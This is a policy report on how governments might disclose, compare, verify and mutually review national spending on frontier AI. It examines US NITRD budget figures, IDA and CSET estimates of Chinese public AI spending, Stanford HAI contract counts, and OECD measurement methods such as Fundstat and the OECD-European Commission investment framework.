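# International verification and mutual review of national spending on frontier AI

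## What would governments be comparing, and does anyone do it now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work and equipment that produce them. Companies build most of these models, chiefly in the United States and China, and governments pay for part of the work. Under international verification, governments would report to each other what they and their companies spend on frontier AI, and would have some way to check the reports. Mutual review would be less strict, with governments questioning each other about the figures. Both have precedents. Many states report their military budgets to the United Nations each year, and members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, examine each other's foreign aid. No public agreement provides for verification or mutual review of spending on frontier AI.

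Spending is an attractive thing for governments to compare because they cannot look inside a rival's unreleased model, but any large AI project has to pay for chips, buildings, electricity and well-paid staff. The first difficulty is deciding which payments to count.

### What counts as spending on frontier AI

National AI spending, in the widest sense, is all the money anyone spends on AI within a country's jurisdiction. Public AI spending is the government's part of that total, and it takes several forms.

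Research grants are the form of spending most people picture. A legislature passes an appropriation, which is permission to spend. An agency then awards the money to universities and firms and pays it out over several years. These payments are called outlays. A government can therefore honestly give two different numbers for the same year, one for appropriations and one for outlays.

Spending on military and intelligence programmes is harder to see. Agencies keep part of these budgets secret, and the same AI models, chips and engineers serve both civilian and military purposes. An army that buys access to a commercial model may well record the cost under software or logistics.

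Some governments provide computing power instead of cash. Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, gives the example of Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released openly in September 2025. Its makers used more than 10 million GPU hours on public machines (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). An accountant has to assume a price per hour to include that computing in a table of spending. Ten million hours would come to $20 million at $2 an hour, or $40 million at $4 an hour. European states also pool money for supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC, so a careless accountant could count the same machine twice, in a national budget and in the EU's.

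Government share purchases and loans are also hard to count. In 2024 Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund, bought the chemicals firm JSR for $6 billion. JSR makes photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that every advanced chip factory needs. By May 2026, according to Christoph, the fund was considering a sale because the AI boom had pushed up the value of firms across the chip supply chain. If it sells at a profit, the purchase could count as $6 billion of AI spending or as nothing, depending on whether governments compare cash paid out or the net cost to the state. They would also have to decide whether photoresists count as AI spending at all, since they are also used to make chips for phones and cars. Loans raise the same problem, because the borrower is supposed to repay the money and the subsidy lies in the low interest rate.

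Tax relief has value, but no money leaves the treasury. To put a figure on a tax holiday and discounted electricity for a data-centre developer, someone has to estimate what the developer would have paid without them and whether it would have come anyway.

All of this is small next to what companies spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after first-quarter earnings and reported by Tom's Hardware. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, now mainly chips, servers and data centres for these firms. The four firms' planned total is more than 200 times what the US government counted as its own spending on AI research and development in the mid-2020s, which was roughly $3 billion a year.

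The ratio is crude. The company figure includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres abroad, and leaves out salaries and electricity. The public figure leaves out classified work and everything that is not research. But even if only half of the company money went to AI and true public spending were ten times the official tally, companies would still outspend the government by about twelve to one. A scheme that compared only government budgets would therefore miss nearly all of the American money. It would miss less in China, where state-backed funds buy stakes in technology companies and the line between public and private is harder to draw.

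Spending that crosses borders is also hard to assign to one country. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres outside China, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a Shanghai firm rents chips in Malaysia, for example, the spending could be counted under Malaysia, where the chips are, or under China, where the payer is. A statistician could defend either method, but a rival government worried about Chinese models would care about who paid.

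Spending also doesn't track power very closely. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of photoresists and two other chemicals to South Korea. The restrictions cost no public money, yet they sent South Korea looking for suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. Christoph argues that the $6 billion purchase of JSR added little to the power Japan already had through its export laws. If he is right, a table of AI spending would have included the purchase but missed the export restrictions, which were more effective.

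### Disclosure, comparison, verification and mutual review

People who call for openness about AI spending may have any of four activities in mind.

Disclosure means a government publishes its own figure, as when a defence ministry sends its yearly spending to the United Nations. Comparison puts figures from different countries on one scale. For example, an economist might convert a Chinese budget into dollars at purchasing-power parity, an exchange rate at which the same sum buys the same goods in both countries. Verification means gathering evidence, independent of a state's own word, on whether its declaration is true or its promise kept. The United States and the Soviet Union did this by counting each other's missile silos from satellites. In mutual review, also called peer review, governments examine and question each other's reported spending or policies. Officials from two aid-giving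 countries, for example, might spend a week asking a third where its aid money went.

Governments can compare, verify or review spending without doing the other two. An economist can compare two budgets that are both false. Inspectors could count every chip in a building and learn nothing about what the owner paid. A committee can question ministers for years about figures that nobody outside the ministry has checked. The questions may still do some good, because a minister who expects them has a reason to keep more accurate accounts.

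### Why a government might want to know

One purpose of comparing spending is reassurance. A government may fear that a rival is running a secret crash programme to build a decisive AI system, and a rival with no such programme may want to prove that it has none. For this purpose, the estimate needs to include everything large. It could be 30 per cent out on total spending and still reassure if it covered everything, but no degree of accuracy would make up for omitting a classified project.

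Total spending figures are a poor way to detect a secret project or a crash programme. A secret $10 billion project would equal less than 1.5 per cent of the $725 billion that four American firms planned to invest in 2026, well within the error of any outside estimate. A crash programme might also need little new spending. A company that already owns a million chips and uses them to serve customers could switch them to training a new model without changing its capital expenditure. A rival would need to know how the chips are being used, as well as what they cost, to be reassured.

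A second purpose is to share the cost of safety work. Research on how to test and control advanced AI may benefit every country, including those that pay nothing for it, so governments are tempted to let others pay. To divide the cost fairly, they need an agreed definition of safety work, a figure for each state's safety spending, and a base to divide that figure by. The choice of measure can change which country appears to contribute more. Suppose country A spends $4 billion on safety and $200 billion on capability, meaning work that makes models more powerful, while country B spends $1 billion and $20 billion. A spends four times as much as B on safety in cash, but only 2 per cent of its capability spending, compared with B's 5 per cent. Each would argue for the measure that favours it. Each could also improve its ratio by overstating its safety spending and understating its capability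 spending.

Rough numbers are good enough for this purpose, provided that they are rough in the same way for every government. Governments benefit from showing what they contribute, so they will volunteer figures. The risk is that they will overstate their spending by counting ordinary product testing as "safety".

The most demanding purpose is to police a rule, such as a ceiling on capability spending or a minimum share for safety. This requires a precise definition of the spending covered and estimates whose error is smaller than the breach that matters. Suppose two states agree to spend no more than $100 billion a year each, and the best outside estimate can be wrong by 20 per cent in either direction. A state that spends $115 billion might appear to spend $92 billion and pass, while one that spends $90 billion might appear to spend $108 billion and be accused of cheating. Negotiators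 could protect the honest state by treating only estimates above $120 billion as violations, but that would in effect raise the ceiling.

A ceiling set in money also weakens as the price of computing power falls. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, a fixed ceiling of $100 billion allows four times as much after four years. The parties would have to lower the ceiling on a schedule or set it in chips or arithmetic operations instead.

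### What exists in late 2026

Judging by their published terms and press accounts, four new arrangements that might seem suited to exchanging spending figures do not include any request for them. The four are a dialogue between the United States and China, a pair of United Nations bodies, an organisation founded in Shanghai, and an accord between the White House and six companies.

The American and Chinese governments have only recently resumed official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the previous official dialogue took place in May 2024, and that President Trump and President Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed on its format in September, during Xi's visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet, quoted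 in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a separate channel for incident alerts. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two items but still called the technology artificial intelligence.

Even the announcement of the US-China incident channel left open which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The topics proposed for the talks are also not closely related to budgets. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according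 to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing practice is the topic closest to safety spending, but a government can describe how it tests a model without revealing what the tests cost.

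Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The AI result Bessent announced afterwards was the principle that a human should always take part in military decisions that use the technology. China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary, but The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, found no major breakthrough. Both accounts describe a meeting of leaders, and neither mentions a working session at which specialists might have exchanged data. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

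Current circumstances do little to encourage the United States and China to exchange accounts. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said in an interview on his return that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government has good reason not to disclose what it buys if it expects its rival to cut off whatever it depends on. The United States can already see some Chinese purchases without China's consent, because American firms need licences to sell China advanced chips. In the same interview, Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that they may buy under licence.

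Working through the United Nations would include far more countries. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to summarise existing research on AI each year and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to manage the technology. Both cover only civilian AI, which excludes the military programmes where a secret project would most likely sit. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN convened all 193 member states and received more than 1,500 submissions, but the United States took part only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). China wants the UN to have the central role. A UN body would struggle to collect the most important figures with only half-hearted participation from the United States, whose companies plan to invest $725 billion.

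China also convened the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding accord in Shanghai on 16 July. Christoph describes it as an attempt to draw in governments outside the small group that builds frontier systems. He mentions no duty to report spending, but the accord may contain one that he passed over, so this is the least certain of the four cases. Even a strict reporting clause would cover little frontier spending beyond China's own.

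Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page document is domestic and voluntary. Law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describe its four layers: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method.

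An outside auditor is, in a sense, the beginning of verification, but the auditor's task is to find out whether the controls work. A company could meet the terms with a safety team of five people or five hundred, and the accord would not require it to disclose the number.

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered the government to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. American officials must now use that term wherever the law allows. Until there is a definition, an American official who wanted to send China a spending figure would have no official guidance on what it should cover.

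## What do governments disclose about their AI spending?

The US government publishes how much it spends on AI research every year. China's finance ministry does not separate AI from other research in its accounts, so American analysts have estimated AI spending from the ministry's totals and from lists of grants. In Europe, public databases show governments' AI contracts, but there is no systematic record of grants. None of these records separates spending on frontier models from spending on other kinds of AI.

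### The American research figure

The American number comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across federal agencies. A 1991 law requires it to report to Congress each year, which it does in a supplement to the president's budget request. Agencies divide their computing research and development (R&D) among subject categories, now twelve, and report a sum for each. NITRD added a category for AI with the fiscal 2020 request, after a presidential order called for a standard way of counting AI R&D.

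Each project goes into the category that matches its main purpose, so much AI work is counted elsewhere. Research on how an attacker might exploit flaws in an AI system's goals counts as AI, but research that uses AI to defend a computer network counts as cybersecurity, and robots have their own category. NITRD therefore publishes one sum for "core AI", which covers projects mainly about AI, and another for a "crosscut" of the AI work inside the other categories. In the fiscal 2025 request, core AI came to $1.95 billion and the crosscut to $1.36 billion, or $3.3 billion together. An analyst who read only the AI column would miss about 40% of the total, which NITRD warns about in a note to its budget tables.

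The latest edition, NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), lists a request of $2.8 billion for AI R&D in fiscal 2026, including $1.8 billion for core AI. The total is about 16 per cent below the previous year's request. The supplement came out in May 2026, seven months into a fiscal year that runs from October to September. A foreign government relying on it would have had to wait until then to learn how much the president wanted to spend that year. According to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*, the previous edition came out on 27 November, eight weeks into the year it covered.

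NITRD gives "actual" figures for 2024, "estimated" figures for 2025 and "proposed" figures for 2026, but none of them show outlays, the money actually paid out. The "actual" figures are final budget authority, or permission to spend. The 2025 estimates are based on the appropriations Congress enacted, and the 2026 figures are the president's request.

Even specialists can confuse budget requests with spending. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts US government investment in non-defence AI R&D at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. That matches the president's request for that year, so CSIS probably mistook the request for actual spending. The same mistake could matter much more for 2026. The president requested $7.8 billion for all computing research, including AI, a third less than the $11.6 billion estimated for 2025.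 The National Science Foundation's part would fall from $2.0 billion to $0.8 billion. Anyone who read those requests as spending would report a steep fall, even if Congress had not approved the cuts.

Defence is the most confusing part of the record. NITRD calls its AI total "nondefense", yet the agencies on its list include the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Force. The latest supplement lists $359 million of core AI research for fiscal 2024 under the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, and has a separate line for the department's research agency, DARPA. Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence* partly explains the confusion. The fiscal 2023 supplement was the first to include all unclassified defence programmes, so it is hard to compare with earlier years. The count still excludes classified programmes.

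An official AI figure can leave out a large amount of defence spending. For fiscal 2020, the NITRD request for non-defence AI research was $974 million. The Pentagon planned to spend about $4 billion on AI research that year, according to a Bloomberg Government count cited in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). On those numbers, the official figure covered about a fifth of the federal total.

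The later change in coverage doesn't seem to have closed the gap. NITRD's AI total for fiscal 2023 was $3.1 billion. Even if that includes every unclassified defence programme, it is less than the Pentagon alone had planned for 2020. The two totals are probably based on different definitions of AI spending. An AI-enabled surveillance system also includes communications equipment and staff, and as Acharya and Arnold point out, budget documents rarely show how much of the cost is for AI research.

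American analysts have complained about this for some time. In 2024 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, tried to follow five years of federal AI research through agencies' budget requests. SCSP (2024) blamed its difficulties on the lack of standardised, timely and accurate reporting. Congress adds to the problem when it misses its own deadlines and passes stopgap budgets, which make it hard to see how much each programme has received. The group wanted to raise federal spending on AI research from about $3 billion a year to $32 billion, a target set by a national commission in 2021, but anyone tracking the spending would have run into the same gaps. The supplement has since been coming out later in the year.

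Even a prompt and complete supplement would be of limited use for comparing frontier AI programmes. NITRD breaks down AI research spending by agency, including the Departments of Agriculture and Veterans Affairs, but not by purpose, so the same column includes work to make models more powerful and work to make them safe. The figures also cover only R&D, not purchases of finished products.

### What IDA found in China's grant lists

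Much larger figures have circulated for China. In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that total Chinese spending on AI systems had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that the money was public or that it was for research, and nobody has published the method behind the estimate. Commentators nevertheless compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's research budget. The city of Tianjin added to the alarm by announcing a $15 billion fund for the AI industry.

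In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) asked whether any comparison of this kind was credible. They worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit corporation that runs research centres for the US government. Commentators had compared the Tianjin fund with a federal figure that covered only research money paid out by the central government in a year. Colvin, Liu and colleagues pointed out that the fund did not appear to be annual, to come from the central government, to be limited to research or to have been paid out.

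From this they drew up four tests for whether a Chinese payment is comparable with American federal spending on AI research: it must come from the central government, go mainly to AI, go mainly to R&D, and be likely to materialise. For the last test they sorted payments into actual, estimated, budgeted and aspirational. They used NITRD's core category to decide what counted as AI, so that Chinese robotics projects would be excluded just as American ones are.

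They then applied the tests to four channels through which the Chinese government awards money in open competition. These channels were among the most transparent in the system because open competition leaves public documents. The results for 2018 were as follows.

| Funding channel | Money examined | Core AI research found | Comparable with US figure? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation | $3,250 million | $32 million | Yes | Different rules on salaries |
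| National Key R&D Programmes | $3,325 million | $24 million | Partly | Unclear sponsors and matching funds |
| AI Megaproject | $131 million | $82 million | Partly | A budget, with no award amounts |
| Government guidance funds | No complete data | No estimate | No | Money free for any business use |

The National Natural Science Foundation, which mainly funds basic research at universities and institutes, had the best disclosure. Its website lists each award's title, recipient, amount and subject code. The IDA team downloaded the awards of seven programmes, which made up about 70 per cent of the foundation's direct research funding, and checked part of the download against the annual report. For the largest programme, the download contained 222 of the 231 projects filed under the main AI code. Classifying thousands of awards individually was impractical, so the team used the titles of the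 subject codes, counting machine learning and language processing as AI, for example, but not educational technology. By this count, the AI awards totalled 210 million yuan, or $32 million.

The Chinese foundation's grants cannot pay any of the lead scientist's salary, whereas US National Science Foundation grants can cover up to two months of it. Colvin and colleagues therefore ruled out comparing the two foundations, though they accepted a comparison with US federal AI research as a whole.

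The National Key R&D Programmes pay for applied projects with social or economic aims. For 62 programmes, the team found both the call for proposals and the list of winners, which covered 1,216 projects. A keyword search found 61 that might involve AI, but after reading the descriptions, the team judged that only 11 were mainly AI research. Many of the other descriptions used words like "artificial intelligence" for work that had little or nothing to do with it. The comparison is only partial because the documents often do not name a programme's sponsors, so some of the money may come from provinces and cities. Winners must also add their own funds, in amounts that the ministry does not publish, and when the winner is a state institute, those funds may also come from the central government.

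Megaprojects are China's largest research efforts. Colvin and colleagues had enough documents to assess only one, the New Generation of Artificial Intelligence megaproject. The science ministry announced a budget of 870 million yuan ($131 million) for 16 research tasks and later named the 33 winning institutions, but never disclosed how much each received. Colvin and colleagues classed ten of the tasks as AI, assumed that every task received an equal share, and estimated AI spending at $82 million.

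Government guidance funds failed nearly every test. In these funds, a central or local authority puts up some capital, invites private investors and state-owned companies to add more, and buys stakes in businesses. The businesses can spend the money on things like marketing or cleaning. Many funds never raise the sum they announce. Some of the AI funds are not mainly about AI. The Tianjin fund, for example, sets aside 30 per cent of its capital for smart manufacturing and seems to concentrate on robotics. The team could estimate only an upper limit of about $6 billion for 2018, which is the total venture capital that all investors put into Chinese AI companies that year.

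The study's headline figure of $138 million is the sum of the three usable channels, but only the foundation's $32 million passed all four tests. The megaproject's $82 million, nearly 60 per cent of the total, depends on the assumption of equal shares. The megaproject's budget also appears to cover several years of work, although the total is for 2018 alone.

The $138 million covers only the foundation and the key programmes, which together accounted for about 10 per cent of the $60 billion that Chinese central and local governments spent on non-defence R&D that year. Colvin and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could analyse the other 90 per cent in similar detail, and concluded that no credible national comparison with the United States was possible. The $654 million that NITRD reported as the core AI request for 2020 is not comparable with the $138 million, because it covers US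 research as a whole rather than a tenth of it.

Explanations for the gaps differ. A summary of the study published by CSET attributes them to "deliberate obfuscation" by the Chinese government. Colvin and colleagues mostly describe the more ordinary problems of missing documents, unnamed sponsors and mismatched categories. The American record has some of the same faults, and nobody thinks NITRD publishes late to mislead China. A verifier would have trouble telling concealment from poor bookkeeping, because both result in the same missing data.

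### Why CSET's estimate was many times larger

Two months before the IDA study, Acharya and Arnold estimated that Chinese public spending on AI R&D in 2018 was probably a few billion dollars, and at most close to $10 billion. This was very different from the IDA figure, but Acharya and Arnold had set out to estimate the national total, which Colvin and colleagues declined to do.

Acharya and Arnold estimated China's civilian AI spending by measuring AI's share of a sample and applying it to the whole. The finance ministry reported 437 billion yuan ($63 billion) of civilian R&D for 2018, including local governments' spending. About 65 billion yuan of this was for basic research, for which they used the natural science foundation as the sample. AI's share was 1 to 3 per cent according to both a keyword search of the foundation's grants and its own statistics. For the other 372 billion yuan,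 spent on applied research and development, they read the descriptions of 594 planned sub-projects in the key programmes. They counted 22 as AI under a strict standard and 85 under a generous one that included robotics and "smart" systems. After adjusting for the size of each programme and rounding, they estimated AI's share at 3 to 10 per cent. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives between $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion of civilian AI research.

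The military estimate involved more guesswork. The finance ministry's total for science and technology included 309 billion yuan that it did not assign to any line. Acharya and Arnold assumed that up to all of this might be military, that about 60 per cent of it was R&D, and that AI took between 1 and 10 per cent of that R&D. This added between $0.3 billion and $2.7 billion to their estimate. They rated their certainty about the total, $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, as "very low" and asked readers to rely only on its order of magnitude.

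IDA's study by Colvin and colleagues found that core AI received 1.0 per cent of the foundation's money and 0.7 per cent of the key programmes' money. Applying those shares to the ministry's totals, using CSET's method, gives about $470 million of civilian AI research. This is about eight times the $56 million found in IDA's two samples, which covered a tenth of the budget. CSET's estimates of $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion are higher mostly because it used a broader definition of AI projects, and the rest of the difference comes from its guess about military research.

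Colvin and colleagues would not endorse the $470 million figure. Both teams chose programmes where they already knew they would find AI, so the shares may be too high for Chinese research as a whole. But core AI is a narrow category. In the American budget request for 2020, it covered only two-thirds of AI research, and the rest was listed under robotics and other headings. The first error would make the figure too high and the second would make it too low, and no one knows which is larger.

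CSET's estimate shows that the finance ministry's accounts yield tens of billions of dollars a year only if AI is assumed to have taken a far larger share of Chinese research than either team found. But it cannot show which government was spending more, because American plans for fiscal 2020, at about $5 billion including the Pentagon, fall in the middle of CSET's range for China. A later CSET study of military purchases suggested that China's armed forces might be spending more on AI than America's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*.

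Including guidance funds adds another large and doubtful sum. Acharya and Arnold left them out of the research total and estimated their investment separately. They started with 48 funds that seemed related to AI or other strategic technology, with targets totalling $628 billion. Public reports suggested that guidance funds in general had raised no more than a third of what they announced, which cut the figure to $209 billion. One well-documented fund, for computer chips, was investing a fifth of its capital each year. At that pace, which is fast for a guidance fund, the 48 would have invested about $40 billion in 2018. Acharya and Arnold then assumed that the funds were about twice as focused on AI as the research programmes were, which gave an estimate of $2 billion to $8 billion invested in AI.

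Even on assumptions that Acharya and Arnold call very generous, the headline figure of $628 billion shrinks to about 1 per cent of that amount. The top of their range is probably still too high, because it exceeds the roughly $6 billion that Chinese AI companies received from all venture investors that year. Part of each fund's capital is also private. Counting announced funds as spending under a treaty would include enormous sums that nobody had paid, but leaving them out would miss one of the main ways the Chinese state supports its AI companies.

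Local governments pose a similar problem. They carry out much of national technology policy, and Colvin and colleagues thought local governments might spend more on AI research than the central government does. Local officials compete for promotion by advancing national goals, so they have a reason to announce large programmes. CSET's estimate includes local research spending, but only because the finance ministry's national total already included it. Checking that spending against local sources would require searching the websites of many provinces and cities, which fund research in far less standardised ways than the ministries in Beijing.

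Both studies describe 2018, before the boom in large language models, so their totals are no guide to what China spends in 2026. Their methods are still relevant, because an analyst who wanted a current figure would have to choose between a small sum traceable to named projects and a large one based on assumed shares.

### Counting contracts and grants

A more recent approach counts individual awards. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, counts AI-related contracts and grants in the United States and AI-related contracts in several European countries from 2013 to 2024. Each award is a real transaction with a named recipient, so readers can check it.

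For the United States, the researchers used the federal procurement database. They included contracts, grants and "other transaction agreements", which are more flexible. They added up obligations, which are binding commitments to pay, starting when AI first appears in an award. If an agency signed a ten-year software contract and added AI in the sixth year, the first five years would not count. They also corrected for commitments that agencies cancelled early on.

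The twelve-year total was $20.4 billion, including $15.9 billion in grants. The 2024 total was about $5.9 billion, nearly twice the $3.0 billion that NITRD listed as enacted for AI research in fiscal 2024. Purchases of finished products explain little of the difference, since contracts and other agreements came to only $0.8 billion.

Most of the difference must come from grants. According to Stanford HAI, the National Science Foundation supplied 38 per cent of AI grant money in 2024, which works out at $1.9 billion. But NITRD put the foundation's entire budget for computing research that year, from networks to software quality, at $2.0 billion. It is unlikely that nearly all of this was for AI. The Stanford count probably includes the full value of grants in fields such as biology or physics in which AI is one tool among several.

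The count seems to include too much civilian research but too little military work. The Defense Department accounted for 73 per cent of the $4.6 billion in contracts and other agreements, or about $3.4 billion over twelve years. That is less than the $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in 2020 alone. The public database omits secret contracts and work by the department's own laboratories, and the count may also miss AI inside a larger purchase, such as an aircraft.

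The European figures are less complete. The researchers found about $3.7 billion of AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, led by the United Kingdom with $1.6 billion, Germany with $505 million and France with $320 million. They left out European grants because they had no systematic data on them. In the United States, grants made up 78 per cent of the total. If European governments divide their money similarly, the $3.7 billion leaves out most of their spending.

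The European count may also include money that governments never spent. European agencies often buy through framework agreements, which fix terms and a maximum budget for purchases over several years, and the databases typically record the maximum. A ministry that signed a framework worth up to €100 million and then bought €10 million of software could be counted as spending the full €100 million. This makes the recent surge hard to interpret. Germany awarded $207 million in 2024, about 40 per cent of its total for the period, but a few large framework maximums could produce such a jump even if little was spent. Stanford HAI presents the American and European results separately for these reasons.

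The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU budget, reported in May 2024 that the European Commission had not systematically monitored investment in AI. Without such monitoring, it is difficult for a government to give others a reliable account of its spending. The auditors also found that the EU's investment targets were too vague and had not changed since 2018.

The Stanford count of contracts and grants does not include China, but the same report counts large AI computing clusters that governments own or share with companies, using data from the research group Epoch AI. By 2025 China had 85, Europe and Central Asia had 44, and North America had 41. The clusters differ greatly in size, so these counts can't be used to estimate what any government paid.

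## Can figures from different countries be made comparable?

Even if every government published complete and honest accounts of its AI spending, the figures would be hard to compare. One government might classify as AI what another classifies as medicine or defence, and each would have paid different prices for chips, electricity and staff. Statisticians have partly solved the classification problem, but there is more than one correct way to adjust for prices, and the choice of method can change which country appears to spend more.

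### Research has a common definition, but AI does not

Statisticians in OECD countries have used much the same definition of R&D, from the OECD's Frascati Manual, for over half a century. The current edition, *Frascati Manual 2015*, defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new uses for it. To qualify, work must aim at new findings, start from original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and produce results that others could reproduce. The manual divides R&D into basic research, which has no application in view; applied research, which has a practical aim; and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make new or better products and processes.

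By these criteria, training a new frontier model would mostly count as experimental development, because the developers can't be sure how well it will perform or what it will cost. Running the finished model for customers would not count. Work between the two, such as adjusting a model for a bank or a hospital, is harder to classify. The manual describes the same difficulty with military aircraft. After the early test flights, a manufacturer may need up to ten more airframes to fit the aircraft into an air-defence system. Some of that work produces new knowledge and some is routine, and the manual leaves the distinction to "engineering judgement". Accountants at two AI companies could honestly classify similar work differently.

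The manual also excludes work done to copy, imitate or reverse engineer something, since the knowledge is not new. A company that spent $1 billion reproducing a rival's model might report little of it as R&D, while the rival would have reported nearly all of its own costs. A government worried about what the company that made the copy can now do would want to count both companies' spending.

The manual sorts R&D by subject into six broad fields and 42 narrower ones. Biotechnology has four entries and nanotechnology has one, but AI has none, probably because the list groups projects by several criteria at once, including their methods and their area of use. A project that uses machine learning to find tumours in X-rays, for example, fits computer science by method and medicine by use, so AI work is scattered across the list. The manual provides for revisions, so the OECD could add an AI entry,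 but governments would then have to re-sort their old records to show a trend.

Countries can be slow to report figures even when the definition is settled. By March 2026, only nine OECD member countries had submitted official, comparable estimates of their 2025 government R&D budgets (OECD, 2026). Those estimates cover all R&D, which is much easier to report than AI spending.

### Finding AI projects by the words in their descriptions

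Because there is no AI category, the OECD has tried to find AI projects by searching their descriptions. In *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, Yamashita and colleagues (2021) tested this approach, in a system they called Fundstat, on 13 funding databases from eight countries and the European Commission.

The OECD article *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* describes how the team built its list of AI terms. They started with two existing lists, one of them from the US National Institutes of Health. A language program then turned each term into a string of numbers that reflects how writers use it, and searched AI journals for words with similar numbers. The team removed the vaguer candidates and repeated the search in the funding databases. Finally, they divided the list into "core" and ambiguous terms. One core term, such as "machine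 learning", is enough to classify a project as AI. Ambiguous terms, such as "neural network", which can mean a computer program or part of a brain, count only in pairs.

By this method, AI funding in the 13 databases rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Some of that seventeenfold increase came from databases that had no figures for the early years. Among agencies with continuous records, funding rose about fourfold, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. The research news service Science|Business pointed out in *EU, NIH, NSF are the world's largest public funders of artificial intelligence* that the figures are in current prices, so inflation accounts for part of the growth too.

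Unlike national tallies, Fundstat applies one rule to every country, but the rule is broad. It includes projects that use existing AI tools to make discoveries in other fields, so a study of tumours that relies on a standard image classifier counts alongside work on a better classifier. Applicants everywhere also have a reason to mention machine learning when funders are keen on it, and a keyword search will count those mentions as growth in AI research. Colvin and colleagues had to discard most of their keyword matches in Chinese programmes for this reason.

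The coverage is also far from what a rival government would want. Two American civilian agencies supplied more than three-quarters of the AI money the team found over the period. The 13 databases cover only public grants, with none from defence ministries or from China.

Fundstat's most useful feature for an international scheme may be how it handles confidential data. An agency that can't publish its database can run the OECD's program on it and share only the totals. Governments could compare secret grant lists this way without showing them to each other, as long as each believed that the others had run the program on a complete list. Rivals that suspect each other might not believe this.

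### The OECD and European Commission framework

Grant searches leave out companies, which pay for most frontier AI. In September 2025 the OECD and the European Commission published a method that includes them. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) starts with totals that statistical offices already publish and estimates how much of each goes to AI. Acharya and Arnold did something similar for Chinese public research, but the new method covers the whole economy.

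The team first collected each EU country's spending on ten items, including R&D, software, the pay of computing specialists and even brands. They then multiplied each item by an intensity coefficient, the estimated share of that item that is for AI, and added up the results:

AI investment = sum over all items of (total spending on the item × AI's share of the item)

Nobody observes AI's share directly, so the team used substitutes.

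| Spending item | Substitute for AI's share | Estimated EU AI investment, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of computing specialists | AI specialists among all computing specialists | €101.3 billion |
| Software, computers and telecoms equipment | AI patents compared with computing and telecoms patents | €95.4 billion |
| R&D | Average of AI's share of patents and of research publications | €33.4 billion |
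| Organisation, brands and design | AI's share of all patents | €22.9 billion |
| Company training | AI's share of all patents | €3.7 billion |
| Pay of university teachers | AI's share of university programmes | €0.3 billion |

The total for 2023 was €257 billion, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. Private organisations accounted for 73 per cent. Fonteneau and colleagues also compared AI R&D across several countries, and put investment at about €90 billion in the United States and about €10 billion each in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The UK figure looks like a mistake, because the paper's own table gives €5.0 billion, but the OECD's summary page, *Measuring AI investment*, repeats the €10 billion. The comparison doesn't include China, which the team hopes to add.

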